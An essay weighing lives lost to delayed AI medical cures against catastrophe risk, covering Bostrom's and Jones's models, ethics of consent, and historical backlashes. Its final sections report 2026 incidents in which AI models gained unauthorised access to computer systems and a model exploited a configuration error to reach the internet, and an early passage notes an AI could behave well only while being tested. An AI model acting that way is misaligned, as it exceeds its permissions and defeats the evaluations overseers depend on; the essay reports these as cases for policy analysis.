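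This is a good reason to make the end of a slowdown depend on conditions rather than a fixed date. If development can resume once systems pass certain tests, patients can get cures sooner if the systems turn out to be safe. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. An AI that recognised a test and behaved well only while it lasted would pass however dangerous it was. Bostrom also points out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

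### Other ways to make waiting cheaper

Fewer people would die during a delay if medicine improved in the meantime. Suppose people became confident that treatments developed without AGI would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Bostrom calculates that they could then spend 50 years on safety research with a lower total risk of dying than they would face in ten years at present rates. People could plan around these treatments as soon as they were foreseeable, even before they existed.

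He does not estimate how likely this is, and a commenter reasonably complained that he models safety progress in great detail but hardly examines the most important alternative to AGI. The obvious alternatives are specialised tools and trial reform. They are unlikely to cut ageing by 90 percent in five years, but every death they prevent before AGI lowers the hazard in the timing rule. Funding them therefore makes a long pause easier to justify for people who want to live to see its end.

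The years before launch could also become more dangerous. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, because new treatments take years to reach patients.

The timing rule can account for such dangers if *m* also includes any yearly risk that a launch would remove. If waiting exposed everyone to an extra 1 percent chance of death each year, a starting catastrophe risk of 20 percent would have to fall by 1.4 percentage points a year, instead of 0.6, to justify waiting. A risk of war that would be just as high after the launch doesn't count, because launching sooner wouldn't reduce it.

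### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Chad Jones approaches the problem through economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long a society should run an AI that raises incomes but carries the same chance of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off. The risk a society should accept rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

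For example, suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a person's present annual income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, incomes would rise about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33 percent.

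Suppose each doubling of wealth adds only half as much to well-being as the one before. The society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more wealth and have a great deal to lose. On this assumption, even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-time risk above about 14 percent.

Longer lives are different from extra goods, because a rich person can enjoy another healthy decade as much as the last. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without making anyone richer, a person who values each year equally would accept a one-time risk of up to 50 percent. This fits an argument Jones made with Robert Hall in 2007, that people spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer because extra years keep their value better than extra goods do. In 2016 he argued that, for much the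 same reason, it can be right to restrain growth or to direct research towards safety.

Jones's work therefore gives some support to the argument from cures. The prospect of curing disease is a far better reason to accept danger than greater wealth is. But a model with a fixed yearly risk cannot be used to judge whether to pause, because it assumes that waiting never makes AI safer. The model also has to include safety progress, as Houlden's extension of Jones's work does.

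Other economic models differ on whether growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that the world may be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend much on protection. Faster growth could then increase the danger for a while but make people safer in the long run. Binder (2021), whose model is closer to Bostrom's, found that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate.

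### The 1,400-year life

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. Some commenters found the figure arbitrary and asked why he had not chosen a million. In the simplest timing model, the choice of figure affects the result much more if the gain is small than if it is huge. The table keeps his hazard of 2.5 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent, which falls by a tenth each year.

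| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 10.8 years |
| 120 | 67% | 4.2 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 5 months |

The second row roughly matches Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan. The best length of time to wait is almost the same whether superintelligence gives people 1,400 years or a million, but it depends heavily on whether superintelligence can slow ageing at all. Nobody has shown that ageing can be slowed in people, so a reader might expect the argument to fail if the chance is small.

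The claim holds up better if the reader counts years of life, mostly because of a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose AI has only a 1 percent chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people live another 40 years. A one-year slowdown would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.18 percentage points to break even, four times the middle estimate at the start of this comparison. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to cut the risk by 0.55 points.

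A 3 percent discount rate lowers the figure for a 1 percent chance from 0.18 points to about 0.01. Strong risk aversion would also lower it. So two people who agree that an ageing cure is unlikely can still differ more than tenfold on how much a slowdown has to achieve, depending on how much they value years in the distant future.

### Safety progress during a pause

How quickly waiting lowers the risk matters more than any other input, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom's figures of 70, 25 and 5 percent are illustrations. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Barnett is about this rate.

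The lower the starting risk, the larger the share of it a delay must remove to be worthwhile. If ageing is curable and the risk is 1 percent, a one-year wait has to remove about three-quarters of that risk to be worthwhile at actual death rates. If the risk is 20 percent, removing about 3 percent of it is enough. Barnett's opposition to a pause therefore follows naturally from his low estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could disagree with him even if they expected safety research to reduce it only slightly.

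Assuming steady proportional progress is also optimistic, because it means that research can eventually remove almost all of the danger. But some problems may appear only once people use the system. Suppose half of a 20 percent risk comes from such problems, and research removes a tenth of the other half each year. At actual death rates, the best wait then falls from about nine years to four and a half.

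Safety research could also stop altogether during a pause, in which case the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A pause that gave safety researchers access to powerful models and enough computing power could reduce that risk a lot, so the terms of a pause matter as much as its length.

### A single launch date

In all of Bostrom's models, people launch superintelligence on a single day, and it either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom accepts that the real process may be more gradual but expects the main tradeoffs to remain. They probably would, though two things would change.

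The models treat a finished AI in Phase 2 as harmless until people decide to use it, but it could escape during research, or someone could steal it. OpenAI's agents attacked other computers in the summer of 2026, although no one had decided to launch a superintelligence. If keeping the finished system carries a risk each year, a late pause provides less safety, and it may be better to slow down before building the system.

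Benefits and risks may also come in instalments. Ten successive models that each carry a 2.2 percent risk together carry a risk of about 20 percent. If the first few can deliver most of the cures for known diseases and only the last can cure ageing, a society can build the early ones and wait before building the rest. It would also learn from each step whether its estimates of the danger were right. A reader should therefore compare the risk of the next model with the treatments it would bring, not with everything that superintelligence might eventually do.

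## Deciding whose lives count and who may accept the risk

Comparing delayed cures with catastrophe by counting deaths involves moral choices. The figures so far include only people alive today, count a death from an untreated disease the same as a death caused by AI, and give everyone equal weight. They also don't account for whether anyone agreed to the risk. A reader who accepts every number can still reach the opposite conclusion by changing one of these choices.

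### Future people

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, whether or not they would exist anyway. Bostrom's 2026 models leave those people out, but his most influential essay on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is about them. It starts with an argument that seems to favor hurrying. If ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own, it could hold 10²³ people. We would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling it.

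He concludes, however, that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay loses a thin slice of the future and extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth one percent of a billion years, so it would justify a delay of ten million years. A one-year slowdown would have to cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a point, compared with 0.045 points in the middle estimate. (According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss of the whole future, not for the cost of delay.)

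The conclusion holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity stays at its present size for another 1,000 years and people live to about 80, roughly 100 billion more people will be born. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, then on the middle estimate a one-year slowdown would need to cut the risk by only 0.003 percentage points. A ten-year delay of a cure for ageing would need to cut it by about half a point, instead of seven. Barnett would then be wrong to refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point.

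There is a serious reason for leaving future people out. A policy as large as an AI slowdown would change whom people meet and when they have children, so different people would be born. They could not complain that the slowdown had made their lives worse, because without it they would never have existed. And if humanity died out, the people who were never born would not exist to be harmed. But the same reasoning implies that burying nuclear waste that leaks in 300 years may wrong nobody, and few people accept that. The impersonal view also has an unattractive implication, which is that the interests of everyone now alive count for very little next to those of all the people who could live later.

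Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each life then in progress, a harm he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 percent chance that some people then alive would live long enough to share in the far future. Anyone who wanted that for them had to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they would die of old age first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder concludes that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage selfish developers to launch sooner, and the overall risk might not fall.

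### Barnett's objection to *Astronomical Waste*

In the post that sets out his trade-off, Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning applies to an asteroid but not to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably still be running, and it could build its own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people alive that would not leave the universe empty. If he is right, only present lives are at stake, and a slowdown must again cut the risk by as much as it had to when only present people counted.

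Several readers disagreed. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before any AI could keep itself running without people. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the AI would stop, so the future would be as empty as after an asteroid strike. Dylan Richardson doubted that AI minds would be enough like ours to build a civilisation. They might, for instance, have only brief experiences that end when a task does.

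Another reader, Denkenberger, wrote that even if AI did build a civilisation, the difference would matter unless its future were worth almost exactly as much as a human one. With 10²³ lives at stake, even a difference of one part in a billion is enormous. Barnett answered that this assumes people would stay in charge for billions of years if they avoided a takeover now. If they would lose control later anyway, a slowdown only delays the loss by a comparatively tiny period. Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control eventually, but did not accept that this is certain.

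Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct. Even if there is a 99 percent chance that people eventually lose control whatever they do now, cutting the present risk by one percentage point adds a one in 10,000 chance of a future with 10²³ people, or 10¹⁹ lives on average. It is harder to know which future would be better. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation is equally likely to be better or worse than a human one would expect no gain, on average, from preventing the replacement. Barnett leans towards this view because he sees no reason why a silicon mind should matter less than one made of cells. A reader who thinks AI systems would feel nothing, or would want things that nobody should want, has a strong impersonal reason to accept delay.

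People who think the risk is high don't need to settle this dispute. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% or more. With eight billion lives at stake, he sees little need to argue about people who might live a million years from now.

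### Killing, harming and failing to help

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Andreessen treats a slowdown as killing when he calls it "murder", and the comparison to a gunman who stops a surgeon is a milder version of the same argument.

In one online exchange about that comparison, the defender of faster AI said that a cancer patient who dies because someone blocked the cure has been harmed, whatever anyone calls it. The defender accepted that a person who merely decides not to work on medicine harms nobody, but argued that a government that forces companies to stop is different because it prevents a rescue that others were willing to attempt.

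The critic replied that patients don't sue a scientist who retired a year too early to find the cure, or an agency that turned down the grant, but they do sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer. The critic thought that even if someone forced the scientist to retire, the person wronged would be the scientist, because patients have no right to the results of research that nobody has done yet.

This reply goes too far. If a government banned a safe drug that worked, most people would say it had wronged the patients who died, even though they had never owned the drug. The forced retirement seems different mainly because nobody knows whether the scientist would have found anything.

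The critic had a stronger argument about the danger to everyone else. Suppose the factory makes a cancer drug and its fumes might kill the whole town. Some patients would die if it closed, but they have no claim to a drug whose production puts their neighbours' lives at risk. The defender conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Whether a slowdown is more like a gunman or a safety inspector therefore depends on the same risk estimates as before.

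The distinction affects the arithmetic less than the heated language suggests. The break-even figures already count a death from delay as equal to a death caused by AI, so fully accepting the gunman comparison doesn't change them. If blocking a rescue is only a tenth as bad as killing, the figures fall to a tenth of their size. In the middle estimate, a one-year slowdown would then have to cut the risk by 0.0045 points instead of 0.045. The figures should rise only for someone who thinks that deliberately holding back a cure is worse than accidentally killing people. That view is hard to defend here, since neither the legislator nor the company wants anyone to die, and both know that people might.

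Whether a slowdown is voluntary or imposed also matters. If Anthropic delayed training its next model by a year, it would be declining to attempt a rescue, which even the defender of faster AI did not count as harm. A law that stopped every company would block companies willing to attempt one. The same number of patients might die in either case, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths should judge the two alike.

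### Who gains from an earlier launch

Bostrom points out that no launch date is best for everyone. Old and sick people are more likely to die during a delay. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.

The rule for when waiting is worthwhile shows how large the conflict is. The table is based on the assumptions that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today and that a successful launch would immediately give everyone a very long life.

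| Person's chance of dying within a year | Fall in catastrophe risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (healthy, early twenties) | 0.06 points |
| 0.76% (world average) | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | No fall is enough |

Someone in the last row has a 50 percent chance of living another year, so they should prefer a launch today with an 80 percent chance of success to a perfectly safe launch in a year. A healthy 22-year-old should be willing to wait a year for almost any improvement in safety.

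Much of this conflict depends on treatments arriving as soon as the AI does. If they need ten years of trials, an early launch exposes a patient who is certain to die within two years to the risk without any benefit. A one-year delay then most harms people likely to die about ten years from now, many of whom feel well today. Emma Pierson, who has a high risk of cancer, might be one of them, yet she prefers to wait.

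Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and concludes that it shortens the best wait. For example, suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people are old or sick and have a 5 percent chance of dying this year, while the other 900 have a 0.3 percent chance. If everyone counts equally, a year's wait is justified only if it lowers the catastrophe risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If the 100 count three times as much as the others, it has to lower the risk by about 1.2 points.

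This result depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom prefers to compare people's total lifespans rather than the years they have lived so far. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. Comparing total lifespans makes their claims equal. In rich countries, this comparison would still give the old extra weight on the whole, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer than people who are now about 80.

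The main alternative is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which says that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond 70 adds little. Anyone who holds it should want a much longer wait, because AI could deprive the young of the normal lifespan they can now expect, and the centuries it might add would be worth little. The view has some appeal, and public health systems often give more weight to early deaths. Bostrom thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that most of them still valued additional life highly, even in hospital.

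### Unequal access to the cures

Bostrom's claim about the poor is less secure. He notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. So on average, the poor have less time to wait for treatments. But he sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most, and the poor gain from an early launch only if the treatments reach them.

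The next table shows how much this could matter. It again compares launching now with never launching, for someone with 40 years left to live who may or may not get the treatment.

| Chance of getting the treatment | Highest acceptable risk if it gives 60 years | Highest acceptable risk if it gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 33% | 97% |
| One in two | 20% | 94% |
| One in ten | 5% | 77% |
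| None | 0% | 0% |

On this way of counting, even a small chance of treatment justifies a large gamble if AI cures ageing. If AI leads only to ordinary medical progress, someone with poor access to treatment should accept far less risk than someone with good access, because they would be just as exposed to a catastrophe but would benefit less from the cures. The table leaves out other ways AI might improve a poor person's life.

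Combination drugs for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but AIDS was still killing many young adults in rural South Africa in 2004–2007. The discovery of the drugs had done little for those patients, who needed someone to pay for the drugs and the clinics. Most new drugs do reach poor countries eventually, partly because they become cheap once patents expire, so a delay in discovery can still cause deaths there many years later. But anyone who wants faster AI for the sake of the world's poor should be able to say how poor people would get the treatments.

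### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

All this assumes that someone has the right to choose a date on behalf of everybody else. Häggström doubts that AI companies have that right. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asked, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives his company's models might endanger.

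Refusing is easy in this example because nobody needs those five minutes. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, many families would tell the driver to jump. That case is much closer to Bostrom's heart patient. But even a dying passenger has no right to make the decision for a coach full of strangers.

People have made such decisions before without asking those at risk. Before the first test of a nuclear bomb in 1945, some of the physicists on the project studied whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The government tested the bomb anyway. The physicists' conclusion was right, but nobody outside the project had a say.

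Medicine deals with such cases through informed consent, in which patients learn the risks and may refuse. Häggström accepts that this is hard to apply to AI. If each of eight billion people could veto a large project, none would go ahead, but without a veto some people would have to bear a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which Häggström calls a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset."

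Supporters of faster AI can answer that patients have not consented to a slowdown either. This is a fair point, but giving everyone a veto would not settle the matter, because a healthy student could veto the launch and a cancer patient could veto the pause. Someone has to decide for both of them, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a company that profits from the launch. But no legislature represents the whole world, and Häggström does not explain who could organise a global vote.

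Barnett would start from a presumption of liberty. He argues that caution is not a neutral default, because a government can impose it only by force. He can think of no case in which general caution about a large technological change clearly turned out to be right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. The comparison is limited because industrialisation did not carry a risk of killing everyone. People are also not usually free to run experiments that endanger others who have not agreed to the risk.

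Majority rule has a weakness that Häggström does not discuss. Most voters in any year are not about to die, and they could keep choosing delays that suit them but harm a sick minority. Bostrom similarly worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

Accepting one gamble also doesn't mean accepting a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction in exchange for what AI could do, and he calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because at 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A voter asked to accept a 2 percent risk should therefore ask whether that is the total risk or the risk from each model.

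### What people would agree to

Häggström also thinks Bostrom's models misdescribe what people want, because most people care about more than how many good years they get themselves. He says he cares about future generations. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd.

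Bostrom allows for love of family but expects its effects to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Häggström objects that this covers only people already alive. But governments rarely give much weight to foreigners, let alone to people who might live thousands of years from now, so Bostrom's concern for everyone alive is already broader than that of ordinary politics.

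Häggström's remark about the average person is a guess, and he cites no survey. People are often bad at guessing what others would give up for a longer life. In the hospital study, people making decisions for the elderly patients consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to trade away time. A healthy campaigner could make the same mistake about the sick, and an executive excited by the idea of living for centuries could misjudge everyone else.

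Polls could provide better evidence, but their wording would matter a great deal. "Should companies slow down AI to make it safer?" leaves out the patients, while "Should the government delay AI that could cure cancer?" leaves out the danger. It would be fairer to ask about a one-year slowdown that would lead to about 3.7 million more deaths from disease worldwide and cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10 percent to 9. Even then, the presentation could change the answer. For an average person, the same slowdown would add 1 in 2,200 to the chance of dying from disease and subtract 1 in 100 from the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Pollsters would need to try both versions, with several different numbers, to find the point where people change their minds.

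They would also need to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, because someone who opposes a slowdown may be willing to take great risks for a cure or may not believe that AI is dangerous. A poll in one country would be weak evidence of consent in the rest of the world. It would also help to compare the answers of the sick and the healthy. If people mainly want to extend their own lives, the sick should favor speed much more than the healthy do. If both groups give similar answers, Häggström is probably right that people care about more than extending their own lives.

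## Allowing for accidents and public backlash

In the cases considered so far, slowing AI delays treatments or, at best, doesn't change when patients get them. Some people who want a slowdown think it could bring cures sooner. They argue that rushing AI makes a serious accident more likely, after which the public would turn against it and progress would stop for years.

For that to happen, the accident has to hurt or frighten enough people to make them distrust the whole field, not just one company. Governments then have to impose new restrictions, or investors and research agencies have to withdraw their money. Finally, the restrictions have to last long after engineers have fixed the fault. A slowdown helps only if it makes the accident less likely or less severe.

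People who make this argument usually point to gene therapy, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. All three fields had long delays, but it is much less clear how much of the delay was caused by accidents.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of a gene he needed. He had an inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood, but diet and drugs kept his fairly mild case under control. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later.

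The researchers had been careless. They enrolled Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was too high under the trial's own rules, and they had not promptly told the FDA about side effects in earlier patients. In January 2000 the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials. The National Institutes of Health then questioned other teams working with the same kind of virus and learned that those teams had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious problems.

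The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017. Gelsinger's death explains at most part of that 18-year wait, because researchers around the world still started roughly 100 gene therapy trials a year in the early 2000s. The methods of the time also had faults that public trust could not have fixed. In 2002 and 2003, French doctors reported that two boys whose immune deficiency they had treated with a different virus had developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted its gene next to one that can cause cancer. Scientists needed safer viruses and took years to find them. Europe, where the FDA has no authority, approved its first gene therapy only in 2012.

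James Wilson, who led the trial in which Gelsinger died, returned to laboratory research, and his team discovered a virus that doctors now use to treat infants with a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The accident slowed researchers down, but it may also have pushed them towards better methods. A delay of two or three years seems more plausible than one of 18, but nobody has measured it.

### Nuclear power

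The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core but released little radiation. Until 2023, no American utility had started up a reactor ordered after the accident.

However, American reactor orders had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. The accident mainly affected plants already under construction, which had to meet new safety rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors finished after the accident typically took about twice as long to build as earlier ones. This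 comparison exaggerates the accident's effect, because the slowest projects were the most likely to be unfinished in 1979. Most of the plants under construction eventually opened, and American nuclear output nearly tripled between 1979 and 2000.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 did far more harm. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and international agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. The accident clearly caused that delay. But worldwide, reactor construction starts had peaked in 1976, ten years before the accident.

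Where countries burned coal instead, air pollution killed people. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas about 3 and nuclear less than 0.1. A large reactor generates around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 20.

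Estimates of the worldwide toll differ widely. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Makarin, Qian and Wang, in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimated that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life. At 12 years per death, that would be about 26 million deaths, or 14 times the number Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented. The two studies used different methods and periods, but a gap that large is a reason to distrust the higher figure. Even a small fraction of 26 million deaths would be far more than Chernobyl caused.

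### Golden Rice

In January 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced a genetically modified rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

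*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that the delay had already caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. The estimate assumes the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not announce a much better one until 2005. Breeders later found that one promising line gave poor harvests and had to switch to another. Opponents and strict rules caused some of the delay, but so did these problems with the rice itself.

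The opposition began without an accident, as nobody had fallen ill from eating a genetically modified crop. Europeans were already suspicious because the British government, after years of saying that beef was safe, had admitted in 1996 that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Plant scientists could hardly have prevented the beef scandal by being more careful. AI developers could likewise work slowly and safely and still face a backlash over something else, such as lost jobs.

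### Two setbacks that passed quickly

The polio vaccine caused a much worse accident than gene therapy did, but the vaccination programme recovered within months. American officials licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, a few hours after scientists announced that it worked. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. They gave about 40,000 people a mild form of polio, paralysed about 200 and killed 10.

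The government withdrew Cutter's vaccine on 27 April and suspended the whole programme on 7 May. It let vaccination restart in stages from mid-May, after inspectors had checked the other manufacturers. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Officials had licensed the vaccine in an afternoon, and that haste contributed to the accident. But parents could see what would happen if they refused the vaccine, and inspectors had traced the fault to one company. A treatment for a disease that people fear can stay in use after a bad accident, which weakens the prediction that an AI accident would stop medical research for many years.

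No accident prompted the pause in recombinant DNA research. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, ending a pause of about seven months.

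The rules that followed caused some delay too. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a British military laboratory because American rules required such tight containment for work with human genes. Their experiment failed. The company Genentech avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, and its insulin reached patients in 1982. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so few people can have died because of the wait.

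Supporters of caution credit the pause with preventing a backlash. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, which fits their account. But the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, so there might have been no accident even without a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have now had accidents of their own. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an outside firm's mistake in setting up a test and to faults in the models, such as a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

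Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI had already done the same, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted most of this training, but some of the riskier kinds were still on hold, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

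OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

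In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the replacement does better work at lower cost, so customers who waited may have got a better model than the one withheld.

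These episodes support the argument on a small scale. If someone had spent a few days checking Anthropic's test environment, the company might have avoided stopping tests for weeks. The delays were short, but even short delays matter if AI's effect on medicine is large enough. On the middle estimate, a one-year slowdown would lead to 3.7 million deaths, so an 11-day delay to all advanced AI would lead to about 110,000. OpenAI's pause almost certainly had a much smaller effect, because researchers kept the models they already had and could use other companies' models.

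Events since then do not look like a freeze. Anthropic's flotation in mid-November raised a record $107 billion-plus, according to AWP's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, but the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed this largely on a slow start for GPT-6.2, not on a loss of trust.

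Voters are less happy about AI than investors are. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an exit poll reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a pause. He said that 46 of 47 communities that voted on new data centres had chosen to halt or limit them (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). The accidents probably explain only part of this anger. People also object to data centres because of electricity bills, noise and water use, and would do so even if there had been no accidents.

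Company leaders have moved in the same direction. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Amodei had delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI's leaders had called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. But the accord that companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). By early December the accidents had contributed to public distrust and short pauses, but not to a long national ban.

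### When a slowdown repays itself

A slowdown of *D* years delays treatments for certain. Without it, an accident might cause a freeze of *F* years. If every year of delay leads to the same number of deaths, the slowdown repays itself when it cuts the chance of the freeze by at least

*D* ÷ *F*.

For a one-year slowdown and a 15-year freeze, that is one-fifteenth, or about 7 percentage points. On the middle estimate, the slowdown leads to 3.7 million deaths and the freeze to about 56 million. On the high estimate, both numbers are about eight times as large, so people who disagree about how much AI will do for medicine can still agree on this threshold. It depends mainly on how long the freeze would last.

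| Length of the freeze | Six-month slowdown | One-year slowdown | Two-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17 points | 33 points | 67 points |
| 15 years | 3 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 30 years | 2 points | 3 points | 7 points |

The top row applies if AI would lose about three years, as gene therapy may have. In that case, a one-year slowdown would almost never be worth it for this reason alone. The bottom row applies if AI would follow the path of nuclear power in Italy.

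The thresholds are a little too low, because ordinary research would still find some of the cures during a freeze. If those cures are evenly spread between 0 and 30 years away without new AI, a 15-year freeze does only as much harm as delaying them all by a little over 11 years. This raises the break-even for a one-year slowdown from 7 points to about 9. It would rise further if some countries ignored the freeze and shared their cures.

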